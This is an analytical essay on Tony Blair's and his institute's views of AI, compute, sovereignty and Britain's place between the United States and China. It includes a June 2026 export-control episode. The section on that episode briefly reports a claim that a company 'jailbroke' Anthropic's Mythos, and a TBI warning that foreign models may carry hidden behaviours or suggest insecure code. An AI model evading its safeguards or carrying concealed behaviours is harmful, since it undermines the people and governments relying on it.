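# Tony Blair on AI, national power and the rivalry between the United States and China

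## How Blair sees China and its rivalry with the United States

Tony Blair, prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007, has advised governments around the world since leaving office. He has come to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) helps determine which countries are powerful. In his view, the United States and China lead, India will probably join them, and every other country, including Britain, must find allies and adopt AI quickly or decline.

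After leaving Downing Street, Blair spent years as envoy of the Quartet, through which the United Nations, the United States, the European Union and Russia tried to mediate between Israelis and Palestinians. He now leads the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a not-for-profit organisation that publishes policy papers and advises governments. Its teams live in a country and work beside the president's or prime minister's staff, while Blair talks to the leader. He described this arrangement to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the 2024 interview *Tony Blair*, and said it covered roughly 40 countries. A year later he said almost 50. TBI's staff also often write about AI and China under the institute's name, and their views are not necessarily his.

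Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, so a country that controls the best chips has some influence over who else can build such models. The United States has used that influence through export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips.

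### Blair on China, 2018 to 2026

In October 2018, Blair already thought China would very likely achieve its government's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 (Blair 2018, *Tony Blair's Foreword to A New Deal for Big Tech*). He wrote that China was the only country whose technology companies came anywhere near Silicon Valley's, and that a different approach to rights and freedoms would drive its dominance in AI. He wanted the United States and the European Union to write the rules for technology together because he did not expect a worldwide agreement. The foreword was about regulating internet companies, and it discussed China as a commercial rival with different values, without mentioning armies or Taiwan.

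In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Blair (2022) argued in *Tony Blair's Speech*, the annual lecture at the Ditchley Foundation in England, that the biggest geopolitical change of the century would still come from China. He contrasted Russia, whose economy was 70 per cent the size of Italy's, with China, which was already the second superpower, had caught up with America in many fields of technology and might overtake it in others. He said China was "not the Soviet Union" and called its status as a superpower natural and justified.

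Blair was worried about President Xi Jinping. Xi plainly wanted Taiwan under Beijing's control, and after Hong Kong Blair thought it virtually impossible that the Taiwanese would agree. He did not predict an invasion in the near term, but he argued that Western governments could no longer plan as if Xi were certain to hold back, because Vladimir Putin had just done something they had thought no big country's leader would be irrational enough to do.

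The policy he drew from this was "strength plus engagement". Strength meant higher defence spending, military superiority in every type of conflict, better cybersecurity, leadership in technology and more effort in the developing world. Engagement meant keeping channels of communication open, staying alert to the possibility that China changes, and rejecting comprehensive "decoupling", the cutting of economic ties. Blair accepted that countries might move some supply chains home or to friendly states for security, but he did not want this to grow into general protectionism.

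Two years later he told Patel that he did not believe in trying to contain China. In the same answer he said that the West had to keep its military and technological superiority, because the Chinese system was to some degree overtly hostile to the West's. These positions are harder to reconcile than Blair seems to think once AI is taken into account.

In June 2025 Blair spoke to Børge Brende, then president of the World Economic Forum, at the Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, China. He said that some people do not want China to be powerful, while others accept that it should be and ask what it will use its power for. He profoundly disagreed with the first group, which he thought small, and said China had every right to be a major power because of its civilisation, population, economy and technology. He took the second group's question seriously, and his answer was almost the same as the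 Ditchley formula. He added that Westerners should learn to see China through Chinese eyes. He also said that the governments TBI works with do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing, because China is most countries' biggest trading partner apart from their nearest neighbour.

The division leaves out people who accept a powerful China in principle but would prefer it to be less powerful than it is because of what Xi wants to do about Taiwan. Blair himself was close to this view in 2022. Neither Taiwan nor Western military superiority came up in Tianjin. His view may have softened, but a guest speaking in China has other reasons to avoid those subjects.

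There he also predicted that by the middle of the century the world would have three superpowers, "America, China, and probably India". Any other country that wanted a place alongside them would have to join with others, he said, because very powerful countries tend to dominate weaker ones.

In May 2026 Blair labelled the forecast "G2/3" in *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future* (2026), an essay aimed mostly at his own party. He wrote that America and China are superpowers now, that India will join them in time, and that all of them will be far ahead of whichever country comes fourth. He classed every other country as a middle power. He praised the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, for visiting China and called it "profoundly mistaken" to treat the country as a modern Soviet Union. But he also wrote that Americans and Europeans identify the same principal threats, and that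 China is the long-term, global one. He repeated the point about scale in November, in an interview with *The Sunday Times*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *布莱尔：英国没有意识到世界变化有多快，已没有足够体量与中美平起平坐* (2026), he named the United States and China as the two main powers and said that Britain was too small to meet them as an equal by itself.

### From AI to rank

Blair does not lay out the link between AI and national power as a formal argument, but the Tianjin conversation and the 2026 essay supply the pieces:

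1. Powerful countries tend to get what they want, and power comes from economic and military strength.
2. AI increasingly determines economic strength.
3. AI increasingly determines military strength.
4. So a country's position in AI shapes its rank.

Blair supports the first step of his argument with brief examples. A strong economy and a strong military made Britain the greatest power of the nineteenth century and sustain America's power now, and China has the second-largest of each. Few people in foreign policy would dispute this.

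For the second step, Blair relies on an analogy between AI in this century and the Industrial Revolution in the nineteenth. In Tianjin he said that the countries that embraced that revolution rose while the others fell behind. He did not estimate how much growth AI will bring or how soon. The analogy gives countries a reason to adopt AI, but it does not show that those that build the best models will keep the benefit.

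The military step in Blair's argument has the least support. He told Brende that the war in Ukraine had changed warfare and that technology was its most important component, but "technology" there includes much besides AI. In the 2026 essay he warned that someone in their front room could quite soon hack into vital national infrastructure and bring it down. He may well be right, but this threatens strong and weak states alike and, if anything, narrows the gap between them.

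Blair also assumes that any power AI creates will belong to the state where its developers are based. The American foreign-policy scholar Adam Segal is more careful in *The AI Balance of Power*. He expects AI to have a great influence on geopolitics but says this influence will depend on how the technology develops. Many leaders of the frontier laboratories believe that models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data, size and compute. If they are right, an AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and transform the whole strategic landscape. Other researchers doubt this. Segal also points out that the ability to build new models, and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses, lie mainly inside private laboratories, which increasingly rival states in power and reach. A government may therefore not control what the leading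 laboratories in its own country make.

The G2/3 forecast is also odd in that it hardly depends on AI. Blair said in Tianjin that Britain could not match the three giants because of their size. He included India without arguing that it will lead in AI, and in 2018 he thought its technology companies were unlikely to challenge China's dominance in AI. He therefore seems to rank countries in two ways, by size and by AI, which give the same result for the United States and China but not for other countries. If size decides which countries are at the top, AI cannot lift Britain into that group and can only affect its place among the rest. But if AI can outweigh size, India could lose its place, and a middle power need not remain one. Blair may well believe that size limits how high a country can rise and AI determines how close it gets to that limit. That would fit everything he has said, though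 he has not spelled it out.

### What TBI's staff expect from Beijing

The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing for "Changes Unseen in a Century"* (February 2026) examines what kind of lead in AI China wants. It is the work of the institute's China analysts, and Blair did not sign it. It is also a forecast, written before China's legislature was due to adopt the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets the country's priorities for 2026 to 2030. It compares the Communist Party's published recommendations for the Plan with the equivalent text from 2020, and finds that mentions of AI had quadrupled and mentions of self-reliance had almost doubled.

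The staff expected the new plan to reverse the previous plan's top two priorities, putting the deployment of new technologies across industry ahead of their development. AI would go into factories, supply chains and medical diagnosis. They thought Beijing wanted to withstand American trade and technology controls and to keep output growing while the population ages. They saw China as choosing deployment at scale over an American-style race to the frontier. Even if American firms remain stronger in frontier models, they argued, China could shape AI worldwide by exporting cheap models together with cloud services, 5G networks and robots.

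Different countries may then lead in different areas of AI. Blair's 2018 prediction about 2030 could prove wrong for frontier models but right for factories. Factories would matter more under his Industrial Revolution analogy, which is about adoption.

Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, reads Beijing's intentions in much the same way but is more doubtful about the results. An action plan of August 2025 called for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Arcesati treats such figures as aspirations, and mentions the view that they mainly tell officials and companies where to direct their efforts. Local governments are short of cash and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She prefers to look at productivity per worker in each industry rather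 than the number of robots installed. Productivity is also a good test of Blair's claim, because AI will not make a country stronger if it doesn't make it more productive.

### A product that is both traded and dangerous

"Strength plus engagement" is easy to apply to missile parts or furniture. It is harder to apply to goods that China and the West trade but that soldiers or spies can also use, such as AI and 5G mobile network technology. Britain had to make a decision about 5G in 2020, and Blair said what he would do.

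In January 2020 the British government gave the Chinese company Huawei a limited role in the country's 5G network, and American politicians objected. In June Senator Tom Cotton said the decision could limit what intelligence the United States was able to share and might put its most advanced aircraft at risk in Britain, according to Reuters' *U.S. senator Cotton cautions Britain over Huawei cooperation* (2020). While officials were reviewing the matter, Blair was asked about it at a Reuters event. He said Britain had to make a call and "it has got to be pro-U.S. in the end", Guy Faulconbridge reported. Blair granted that Huawei's equipment was a lot cheaper, and found it extraordinary that the West had let China gain such an advantage. He sided with Washington because he thought Britain could hardly do otherwise on anything affecting American security.

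Britain then banned Huawei from the network. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributed the ban partly to American sanctions on the company. British intelligence agencies had concluded that the sanctions would disrupt Huawei's supply chains so badly that the agencies might never be able to trust equipment it made afterwards. Relations with Beijing had also worsened over Covid-19 and the crackdown in Hong Kong.

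The formula Blair set out at Ditchley two years later would have fitted either decision. Giving Huawei a limited role could count as engagement with safeguards, and banning it could count as strength, with trade continuing in other goods. Blair decided the matter by a separate rule, that Britain should side with America where American security is at stake. That rule can guide a British government but not an American one, and it gives strange results when the American government changes its position.

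Washington has since done so over chips. The Trump administration relaxed its export controls to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to vetted customers in China. An ally following Blair's rule would have backed the controls and then their relaxation. Arcesati called this very good news for Chinese AI companies short of compute. She also rejected the argument that such sales keep China dependent on Nvidia. In her view, self-reliance is still Beijing's top goal, and China can use foreign chips for its more advanced tasks while Huawei and others gradually catch up.

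Blair's remarks to Patel suggest a firmer rule, which is to put technological superiority first and cooperate only where that allows. If Arcesati is right, this rule would count against selling China the H200. But Blair calls AI a general-purpose technology, and almost any serious trade in it, whether in chips, cloud services or research, adds something to China's capability. Applied strictly, the rule might leave little room for engagement beyond climate, health and trade in ordinary goods.

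It also complicates the distinction he drew in Tianjin. If AI shapes a country's rank, a Western policy of staying superior in AI is a policy of keeping China second. To Beijing, that must look a lot like the containment Blair says he opposes. He could reply that the West needs superiority only in weapons and a few critical technologies, and that China can be rich and powerful without leading in those. That seems reasonable, but he would need to list them, and neither the Ditchley lecture nor the 2026 essay does so.

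People who want a harder line on China emphasise the risks of depending on it. Thorsten Benner, in Foreign Policy's *Britain Knows It's Selling Out Its National Security to Huawei* (2020), pointed to mounting concern that countries relying on Chinese technology for critical infrastructure expose themselves to espionage, sabotage and blackmail. On this view, some kinds of engagement create the weakness that strength is supposed to guard against. The argument is strongest for equipment that is hard to remove, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that removing Huawei would cost Britain billions. The same argument would apply equally to the exports TBI's staff foresee, in which the AI model is supplied together with the network and the cloud.

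The case for more cooperation has had some weak advocates. In Reuters' *Britain jeopardizing China relationship, says Huawei's UK boss* (2020), John Browne warned that a ban at America's urging would throw away Britain's long-standing relationship with China, but he was Huawei's British chairman. Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, appealed more broadly for the two countries to combine their strengths to promote safety, inclusion and prosperity. Krasodomski (2026) is more persuasive in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House after the American AI company Anthropic had warned about the technology's dangers. He took the warning seriously but objected to using it as cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing. One can agree with him without trusting Xi, because if some of the danger comes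 from the AI systems themselves, the Chinese government has its own reasons to want them under control.

Benner and Krasodomski mostly address different questions. Benner is concerned with what a country buys, and Krasodomski with how governments respond to a shared danger. A government could keep Chinese equipment out of its core networks while its scientists work with Chinese colleagues on AI safety. Blair would presumably call that strength plus engagement, and he would be justified. Chips are a harder case, because selling them to China counts as engagement but also gives away the advantage.

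## Compute, chips and dependence on foreign AI

Only countries with chips to sell have to decide whether to sell them to China. Most governments have to buy chips, cloud services and frontier models from American or Chinese companies, and need to know how far they can rely on those companies. Blair answers this question in the foreword he signed for the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), published in January. Five of the institute's staff wrote the paper, according to its press release, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026).

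Blair expects a small number of developers to go on dominating frontier AI because it takes so much capital, talent and energy. He calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, "simply impossible". He therefore argues that AI sovereignty should mean the ability to act with agency and choice, which includes shaping how people use AI in your country, having real options among suppliers, and being able to change course later. On this definition, a country can damage its own sovereignty by keeping foreign AI out. Blair calls going without the best systems "one of the greatest threats to sovereignty today", because countries that cannot use them will come to depend on those that can.

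Blair's argument depends heavily on his definition of sovereignty. In the ordinary sense, a state is sovereign if no outsider can overrule it, so a country running mediocre models on its own machines is more sovereign than one renting excellent models. Blair judges sovereignty by a state's agency, which reverses that ranking. He has a point, since a state that cannot defend itself or run its hospitals well is not free in any way its citizens would notice. But a rented model adds to a country's agency only while its owner keeps supplying it.

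Blair's remedy is for a country to become indispensable in one part of the AI stack, the set of layers on which AI depends, and so gain influence over the rest. This seems right for Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It is less convincing for the assets Blair lists: data, specialised models, regulatory standards, energy and talent. The press release gives the example of the Nordic countries, where cooling a data centre costs less. That will attract investors, but several countries have cold climates, so a company that one of them turns away can build in another.

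The foreword mentions neither chip export controls nor Chinese models. The staff discuss American controls as part of a strategy for security and advantage, mostly without judging them. They are more critical of China, which they think uses a narrative of "openness" to normalise a tightly controlled system.

### Control, Steer, Depend

The staff describe a trilemma. A government wants control over critical systems, the capability that comes from using the world's best AI, and coherence among its regulatory, industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies. They say no state can maximise all three. Control and capability conflict because a home-grown system usually costs more and does less. Coherence seems different, because a government could have consistent policies whether it bought all its AI from California or none of it. When the staff turn to compute, they replace coherence with cost, and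 the trade-off makes more sense.

Their framework divides the AI stack into seven layers: compute, energy, data, models, applications, talent and governance. For each layer, a government chooses to Control, Steer or Depend.

A state Controls a layer if it owns it, holds legal authority over it or has sole command of its operation. Control often means making sure that a foreign provider cannot withdraw a critical system unilaterally, and it does not require nationalisation. The staff cite Japan's investment in its FugakuNEXT supercomputer as one example. A state Steers a layer by influencing it through regulation, government purchasing, partnerships and standards, which works only if the state has enough credibility or market power.

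"Depend" means relying on foreign suppliers, which the staff say a country can do as a "maker" or a "taker". A maker negotiates joint development or technology transfer, as Brazil has done through joint AI laboratories with China. A taker adopts a system wholesale and has little ability to modify or audit it.

The staff insist that these postures are not ranked. Yet they also say that Control protects best against outside shocks and that its drawback is the expense. Most governments would presumably choose it for anything important if they could afford it.

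The Tony Blair Institute paper ends with seven policy levers for governments: securing access to frontier models and compute, spreading AI through the economy, pooling national demand to get suppliers' attention, insisting on interoperable systems, adapting smaller models to local needs, investing in skills, and planning energy supply together with data centres. On access, the paper recommends that countries build enough domestic capacity for inference (running already trained models) and sign multi-year agreements with frontier companies, with guaranteed compute, stable prices, audit rights and "non-interruption clauses". Neighbouring countries could bargain as a bloc. Interoperability is a cheaper safeguard that lets a ministry replace one supplier's model with another's without rebuilding the systems around it.

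### Where the compute is

According to TBI's staff, the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent, and everyone else, mostly in Europe, roughly 10 per cent. They took these shares from May 2025 figures by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. The shares are less certain than they look, because Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, who compiled the underlying dataset, estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of global AI supercomputer performance. They believed the distribution was broadly representative, but TBI's staff presented the figures as shares of the world's total without mentioning the limited coverage.

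A newer estimate still supports them, giving almost the same American share by a different method. In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers used customs records to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for other countries. The Chinese figure needs some caution, because Epoch also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

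The staff also write that only 32 countries host AI data centres. This figure comes from the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, whose work is described in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 132 hubs with AI capabilities, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. The European Union has slightly more hubs than the United States, so the number of hubs is a poor guide to the amount of compute.

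American companies operate 87 of the hubs in the study, The Decoder reported. Even if that includes every hub in the United States, they must run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere. A government can therefore have a data centre on its territory and still need a foreign company's cooperation to use it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, similarly argues that whether legal jurisdiction gives a government control depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and international agreements. TBI's staff criticise companies that sell "sovereignty as a service", with local clouds or hardware bundles that give an appearance of autonomy but deepen dependence.

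### The Emirati and Singaporean bargains

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and energy but cannot make advanced chips. Under a partnership with Washington, it gets secure access to American frontier compute and in return accepts export controls and limits on collaboration with China. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a *New York Times* report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with American companies.

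The UAE has also developed open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them. The staff count the UAE as a success that has turned reliance on foreigners into "a managed asset". They may be right, but the UAE has limited its dealings with China, so it will find it harder to turn there if Washington later changes its terms.

Singapore has kept that option. In one sentence, the staff say that it engages with both Western and Chinese suppliers to spread risk and preserve market access. They do not say what it obtained from either side or how well the policy has worked, so the example illustrates the strategy but is not evidence for it. The strategy also depends on both powers tolerating it. For advanced chips, the UAE largely had to choose between Washington and Beijing, a choice that Blair said in Tianjin such governments want to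 avoid.

### How much Britain should build

Britain is not one of the January paper's six case studies, but the Tony Blair Institute had considered its needs the previous July in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025). That paper advised Britain not to compete in training frontier models. Britain had about 1.8 GW of data-centre capacity, and Pilz and colleagues project that a single leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in 2030 if trends continue.

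The staff compared three strategies. Leaving construction to industry would make Britain an "AI taker". A national effort costing more than £40 billion could produce 15 to 30 GW in five years and allow Britain to train frontier models. However, the staff doubted that Britain could find the money, land or power for this. They recommended building around ten new AI data centres to provide 3 to 5 GW within a decade.

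They gave four reasons for having this compute at home:

- Some data, such as health, nuclear and national-security records, may be too sensitive to send abroad.
- Essential services must keep running even if trusted partners put their own needs first during a shortage.
- Britain will have less influence over the rules for AI if it has little capacity of its own.
- If AI comes to match skilled people at most cognitive tasks, Britain will need compute to deploy it safely and to its own benefit.

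The continuity argument has held up best. The influence argument seems weaker, because Britain built its AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, without much compute.

The target is puzzling. The staff wrote that 5 GW by 2030 would keep Britain at around 3 per cent of global AI computing power, but their starting figure of 3 per cent covers computing power in general, and they acknowledged that much of it is not optimised for AI. If Britain took the full decade, or built only 3 GW, its share would fall. The government forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW by 2030, so TBI was calling for urgency while recommending less than ministers said they needed. The staff could reply that 6 GW was unrealistic, because industrial electricity cost four times as much as in America and connecting a site to the grid could take a decade.

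In the later framework's terms, Britain would Control enough compute for critical services, Steer through regulation and its expertise in testing models, and Depend on others for chips and frontier models. But the staff expected private investors to pay for nearly all of the construction, and many of the likely investors are American cloud companies. A data centre near Cardiff would keep British data in Britain, but if an American company owned it, the British government would not necessarily be in charge.

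### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were under export controls. The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). An official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. To ensure it complied, Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that even cyber defenders in partner countries lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

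A government that had taken TBI's advice and signed a non-interruption clause would have gained very little. The clause would have bound Anthropic but not the Commerce Department, and Anthropic faced penalties for disobeying the department. Only Washington could have promised uninterrupted access. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, and according to The Next Web, a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. That is a single anonymous source, but the order as Axios described it made no exception for any ally. It applied even to Taiwan, so being indispensable to the AI stack did not guarantee an exemption.

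Domestic data centres would have helped only if they had another model to run. The staff foresaw the danger and recommended domestic inference capacity partly as insurance against "export-control disputes or vendor policy shifts". But a British data centre cannot run Mythos without Anthropic's consent, and in June it would have needed Washington's as well. Domestic capacity protects access only to models that a country owns or has already downloaded, so its value as insurance depends on how good the best open-weight model that the government trusts is. Some of those available will be the cheap Chinese models that the Tony Blair Institute's China analysts expect Beijing to export, and the January paper warns that foreign models may have hidden behaviours or tend to suggest insecure code to adversaries. In a later staff paper, the institute urged middle powers to make open-source AI a national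 priority, which would give them more models to fall back on.

Using several suppliers protects a country more against a company's decisions than against a government's. In May, when European banks lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert (2026) described as a close replacement. But OpenAI is also American, and Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

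TBI's position still has a good deal in its favour. The interruption was short, and the order named only two models, so a hospital using an older one would probably have noticed nothing. America also loses by being unreliable. Kerry (2026), of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the embargo undercut the administration's own drive to export American AI at a time when other countries increasingly want sovereignty. In its press release, TBI calls its approach "managed interdependence". Kerry's argument suggests why this might work, since a seller that wants to keep its customers has reason to keep supplying them. That incentive did not prevent the cut-off in June, though it may have helped to shorten it.

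The terms on which access was restored are also a little uncomfortable for foreign customers. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign health ministry might want to know whether that work changed the model, and how.

Advocates of greater domestic control had an answer to this before June. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at the University of Cambridge, argued that states controlling their data and infrastructure gain powers that others lack, such as the authority to audit the algorithms that assess welfare claims or prioritise patients without the vendor's consent. TBI's staff also want audit rights, but mainly through contracts. The Bennett School's approach looks more reliable for systems that a state hosts itself, but owning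 the building and the data does not let it inspect a proprietary model that runs elsewhere.

The disagreement is mostly about how much to pay for a weaker system that nobody else can switch off. Renting the best model is sensible for work that can stop for a month. For benefits payments or hospital records, a government would do better with a less capable one that it controls. Cyber defence is harder because it needs the best model and cannot wait. A fallback may miss a flaw that an attacker with a better model finds. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the June order may be only the start of such controls. If that is right, governments should be willing to pay more for fallbacks than TBI's staff suggested in January.

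### Oracle and the institute

TBI's largest donor is Larry Ellison, a founder of the American software and cloud company Oracle. In September 2025 the *New Statesman* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that he had donated or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Some former employees told them that the money had drawn the institute towards promoting Oracle. TBI denies this and says its work is independent.

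There is a conflict of interest whatever the staff's motives. Oracle stands to gain when governments rent capacity, and it is one of five American companies that together hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Four of the seven outside experts whom the staff thank for advice on the January paper work for Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, which are also interested parties.

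None of this makes the argument wrong. Most countries would be just as unable to afford frontier computing if Ellison had never given TBI anything. The recommendations don't all favour a large cloud company either, since the staff want contracts that let governments move their data and models to a competitor, though Oracle might not object to that because it is smaller in cloud computing than Amazon or Microsoft. The funding matters more where the staff rely on judgement. They wrote that people often overstate the need for domestic compute, but they didn't say how much is enough, and a reader who knows who funds the institute has reason to want a figure.

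## Britain and Europe between the two powers

A country that relies on AI from abroad needs allies as well as suppliers. *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future*, which Blair published on 26 May 2026, set out which allies he thought Britain should have. Keir Starmer was still prime minister, but a by-election was about to decide whether Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, could return to Parliament and challenge him. Blair thought Labour was choosing a leader before it had worked out what it wanted to do.

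Blair starts from two "epochal changes", the shift of geopolitical power towards the G2/3 and a technological revolution led by AI. He sees no point in debating whether this revolution is good or bad, because companies and countries will rise or fall on it either way. He expects a change as large as Britain's between 1826 and 1926, but in far less time. He concludes that middle powers need alliances to do together what only the G2/3 can do alone, and that they have to learn to govern with AI at home.

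Blair says Britain has been losing its alliances. Twenty years ago, when he was in office, it was America's key ally, a leader in Europe and a major aid donor. Now the American partnership is weaker, Britain is outside the European Union, and a later government has abolished the aid department. He fears a "frighteningly insular" Britain that is wary of America because of Donald Trump, treats China as an enemy, is nervous of the Gulf states because they are not democracies and takes little interest in poorer countries.

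Blair puts America first among the powers he wants Britain to have ties with, calling it "the indispensable core of Britain's security alliance". His passages on America cover bases, defence spending and NATO but hardly mention AI, a large omission given how much Britain depends on American companies for computing power. When he discusses technology in foreign policy, it is mainly as an obstacle to rejoining the EU.

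### A reckoning or a rupture

Blair calls Trump's presidency a "reckoning" between America and its allies, while Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, sees it as a rupture. Blair argues that American strategy lists the same main threats as Europeans do: Russia in the Arctic, Iran in the Middle East and, in the longer term, China. Trump has asked NATO's members to spend more, not to dissolve the alliance. Blair adds that the partnership was always unequal, and that earlier presidents knew this but were mostly too polite to say so. He interprets Trump's message as "be bigger and better partners", and thinks Europe should respond by building up its economy and armed forces.

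Blair's argument is weakest on Canada. He grants that its independence "appeared to be put in play", but he uses this to explain why Carney feels as he does, when it is also evidence that Carney is right. Canada is a democracy, belongs to NATO and trades heavily with America, so it has everything that Blair says holds the alliance together. If these ties did not spare Canada, Britain cannot be sure of being spared either. Blair's point about NATO is more convincing, since a president who wanted to be rid of the alliance would have little reason to ask its members to strengthen it.

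Blair's own staff sound closer to Carney than he does. They wrote in the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) that the liberal order built on ties between Europe and America has ended. Blair signed the foreword with the former prime ministers Sanna Marin of Finland and Matteo Renzi of Italy, but the claim is his staff's. He could accept most of it, because he too thinks the old order is going. But he attributes this to the rise of China, India and the Gulf and to a newly militaristic Russia, and denies that America has broken with its allies.

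Blair says that he has worked with the Trump administration, but not that he sits on Trump's Board of Peace for Gaza. Macnair (2026) mentions the seat in *There is an alternative*, published in the communist newspaper *Weekly Worker*. It gives Blair a close view of the administration, and a reason to avoid saying that the president has broken with America's friends. The seat matters when Blair interprets Trump's harsher language, because readers have to rely on his judgement of what Trump really means, whereas they can check his points about threats and NATO for themselves.

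Blair writes that Britain should stay with America "even when it is difficult or unpopular", and recalls doing so in Afghanistan and Iraq. When America asked to refuel its planes at British bases during its military action in Iran, the British government refused. Blair says he understands the reasons but that this is "not the best way to treat our ally". He gives no example of an American request that Britain should turn down. Macnair describes his position as "tailing whoever occupies the White House", and Blair's passages on America do little to rebut that.

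### What Blair wants from Europe

Blair's views on Europe are a better answer to the charge. In Tianjin in June 2025, Børge Brende of the World Economic Forum asked him how Europe could cope if it came under pressure to choose between the United States and China. Blair replied that it needed independent strength, so that it could talk to either on equal terms. This meant a stronger military and a more competitive economy. He thought the key to competitiveness was technology, above all AI, in which Europe "at the moment is not a key player".

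Blair's remedy was the Draghi report, a 2024 study for the European Commission in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made 383 recommendations for a more competitive EU economy. Blair said many people doubted that Europe would carry them out, but he thought it might. By November 2025 Europe had implemented 11 per cent of the recommendations, according to the foreword he signed with Marin and Renzi. The three blamed ministers who protect national energy grids and capital markets, and wanted heads of government to overrule them.

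The Tony Blair Institute counted more than 240 American technology firms worth over $10 billion each, against 14 in Europe, and wrote that America had 17 times Europe's compute. It wants Europe to hold at least 10 per cent of the world's compute, which would match its share of the world economy (press release, *Europe should become a tech power to secure its future prosperity*, 2025). If America has about three-quarters of the total, a ratio of 17 to 1 leaves Europe with between 4 and 5 per cent, so Europe would have to more than double its share while America keeps building.

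In the May essay, Blair asks for a "structured relationship" between Britain and Europe. He keeps the phrase deliberately vague because Europeans are themselves debating whether countries should integrate at different speeds on different issues. Britain does almost half its trade with the EU, more than twice what it does with America, and he wants it to take part in its own continent's debates. But he opposes simply reversing Brexit. He wants Britain to negotiate from economic strength, at "the farthest end of European competitiveness", a position he thinks it has not yet reached.

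Blair also writes that it will be impossible for Britain to return fully to the EU if European policy keeps putting the dangers of technology ahead of its opportunities. He argues that a government cannot call innovation its main task and then tie itself to an environment "essentially hostile to it".

The condition makes most sense for AI itself. UK in a Changing Europe (2026), a research organisation, contrasts the EU's AI Act of 2024, which companies criticise as burdensome and inflexible, with the flexible principles Britain gave its regulators. It says Britain has "seemingly been rewarded with major international investment", though investors also have other reasons to choose Britain. In other areas of technology the two sides have barely diverged. Britain dropped its plans for radical reform of data protection, and its newer rules on digital markets and online safety closely resemble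 the EU's. Rejoining would therefore change less than Blair implies. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU already have to follow the AI Act there, though Britain has no vote on its contents.

TBI's staff also give some reason to doubt that regulation is what holds Europe back. They note that Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook are all older than many of the European rules that people blame, and that the Commission was already worried about falling behind in 1993. The staff want lighter rules, but they also complain of electricity prices more than twice those in America and China, fragmented markets, and €11.5 trillion of household savings held in cash and deposits. The EU could go a long way towards meeting Blair's condition by relaxing the AI Act and still not become a key player in AI.

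### Getting strong first

Blair tells middle powers to join together because they are weak on their own, but he tells Britain to become strong before it joins. The two pieces of advice are in tension, because he accepts that Britain and Europe are both weaker apart, and they stay weaker while Britain waits. The wait could also be long, because his programme for making Britain strong includes planning, welfare, energy, health care and rebuilding the machinery of government.

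According to an article on Newswav, Blair had warned that Britain could not even discuss rejoining the EU until it had recovered its strength. In the essay he is more flexible. He wants dialogue to begin now, along with partnerships on defence and energy, and would leave the eventual settlement until Britain is stronger.

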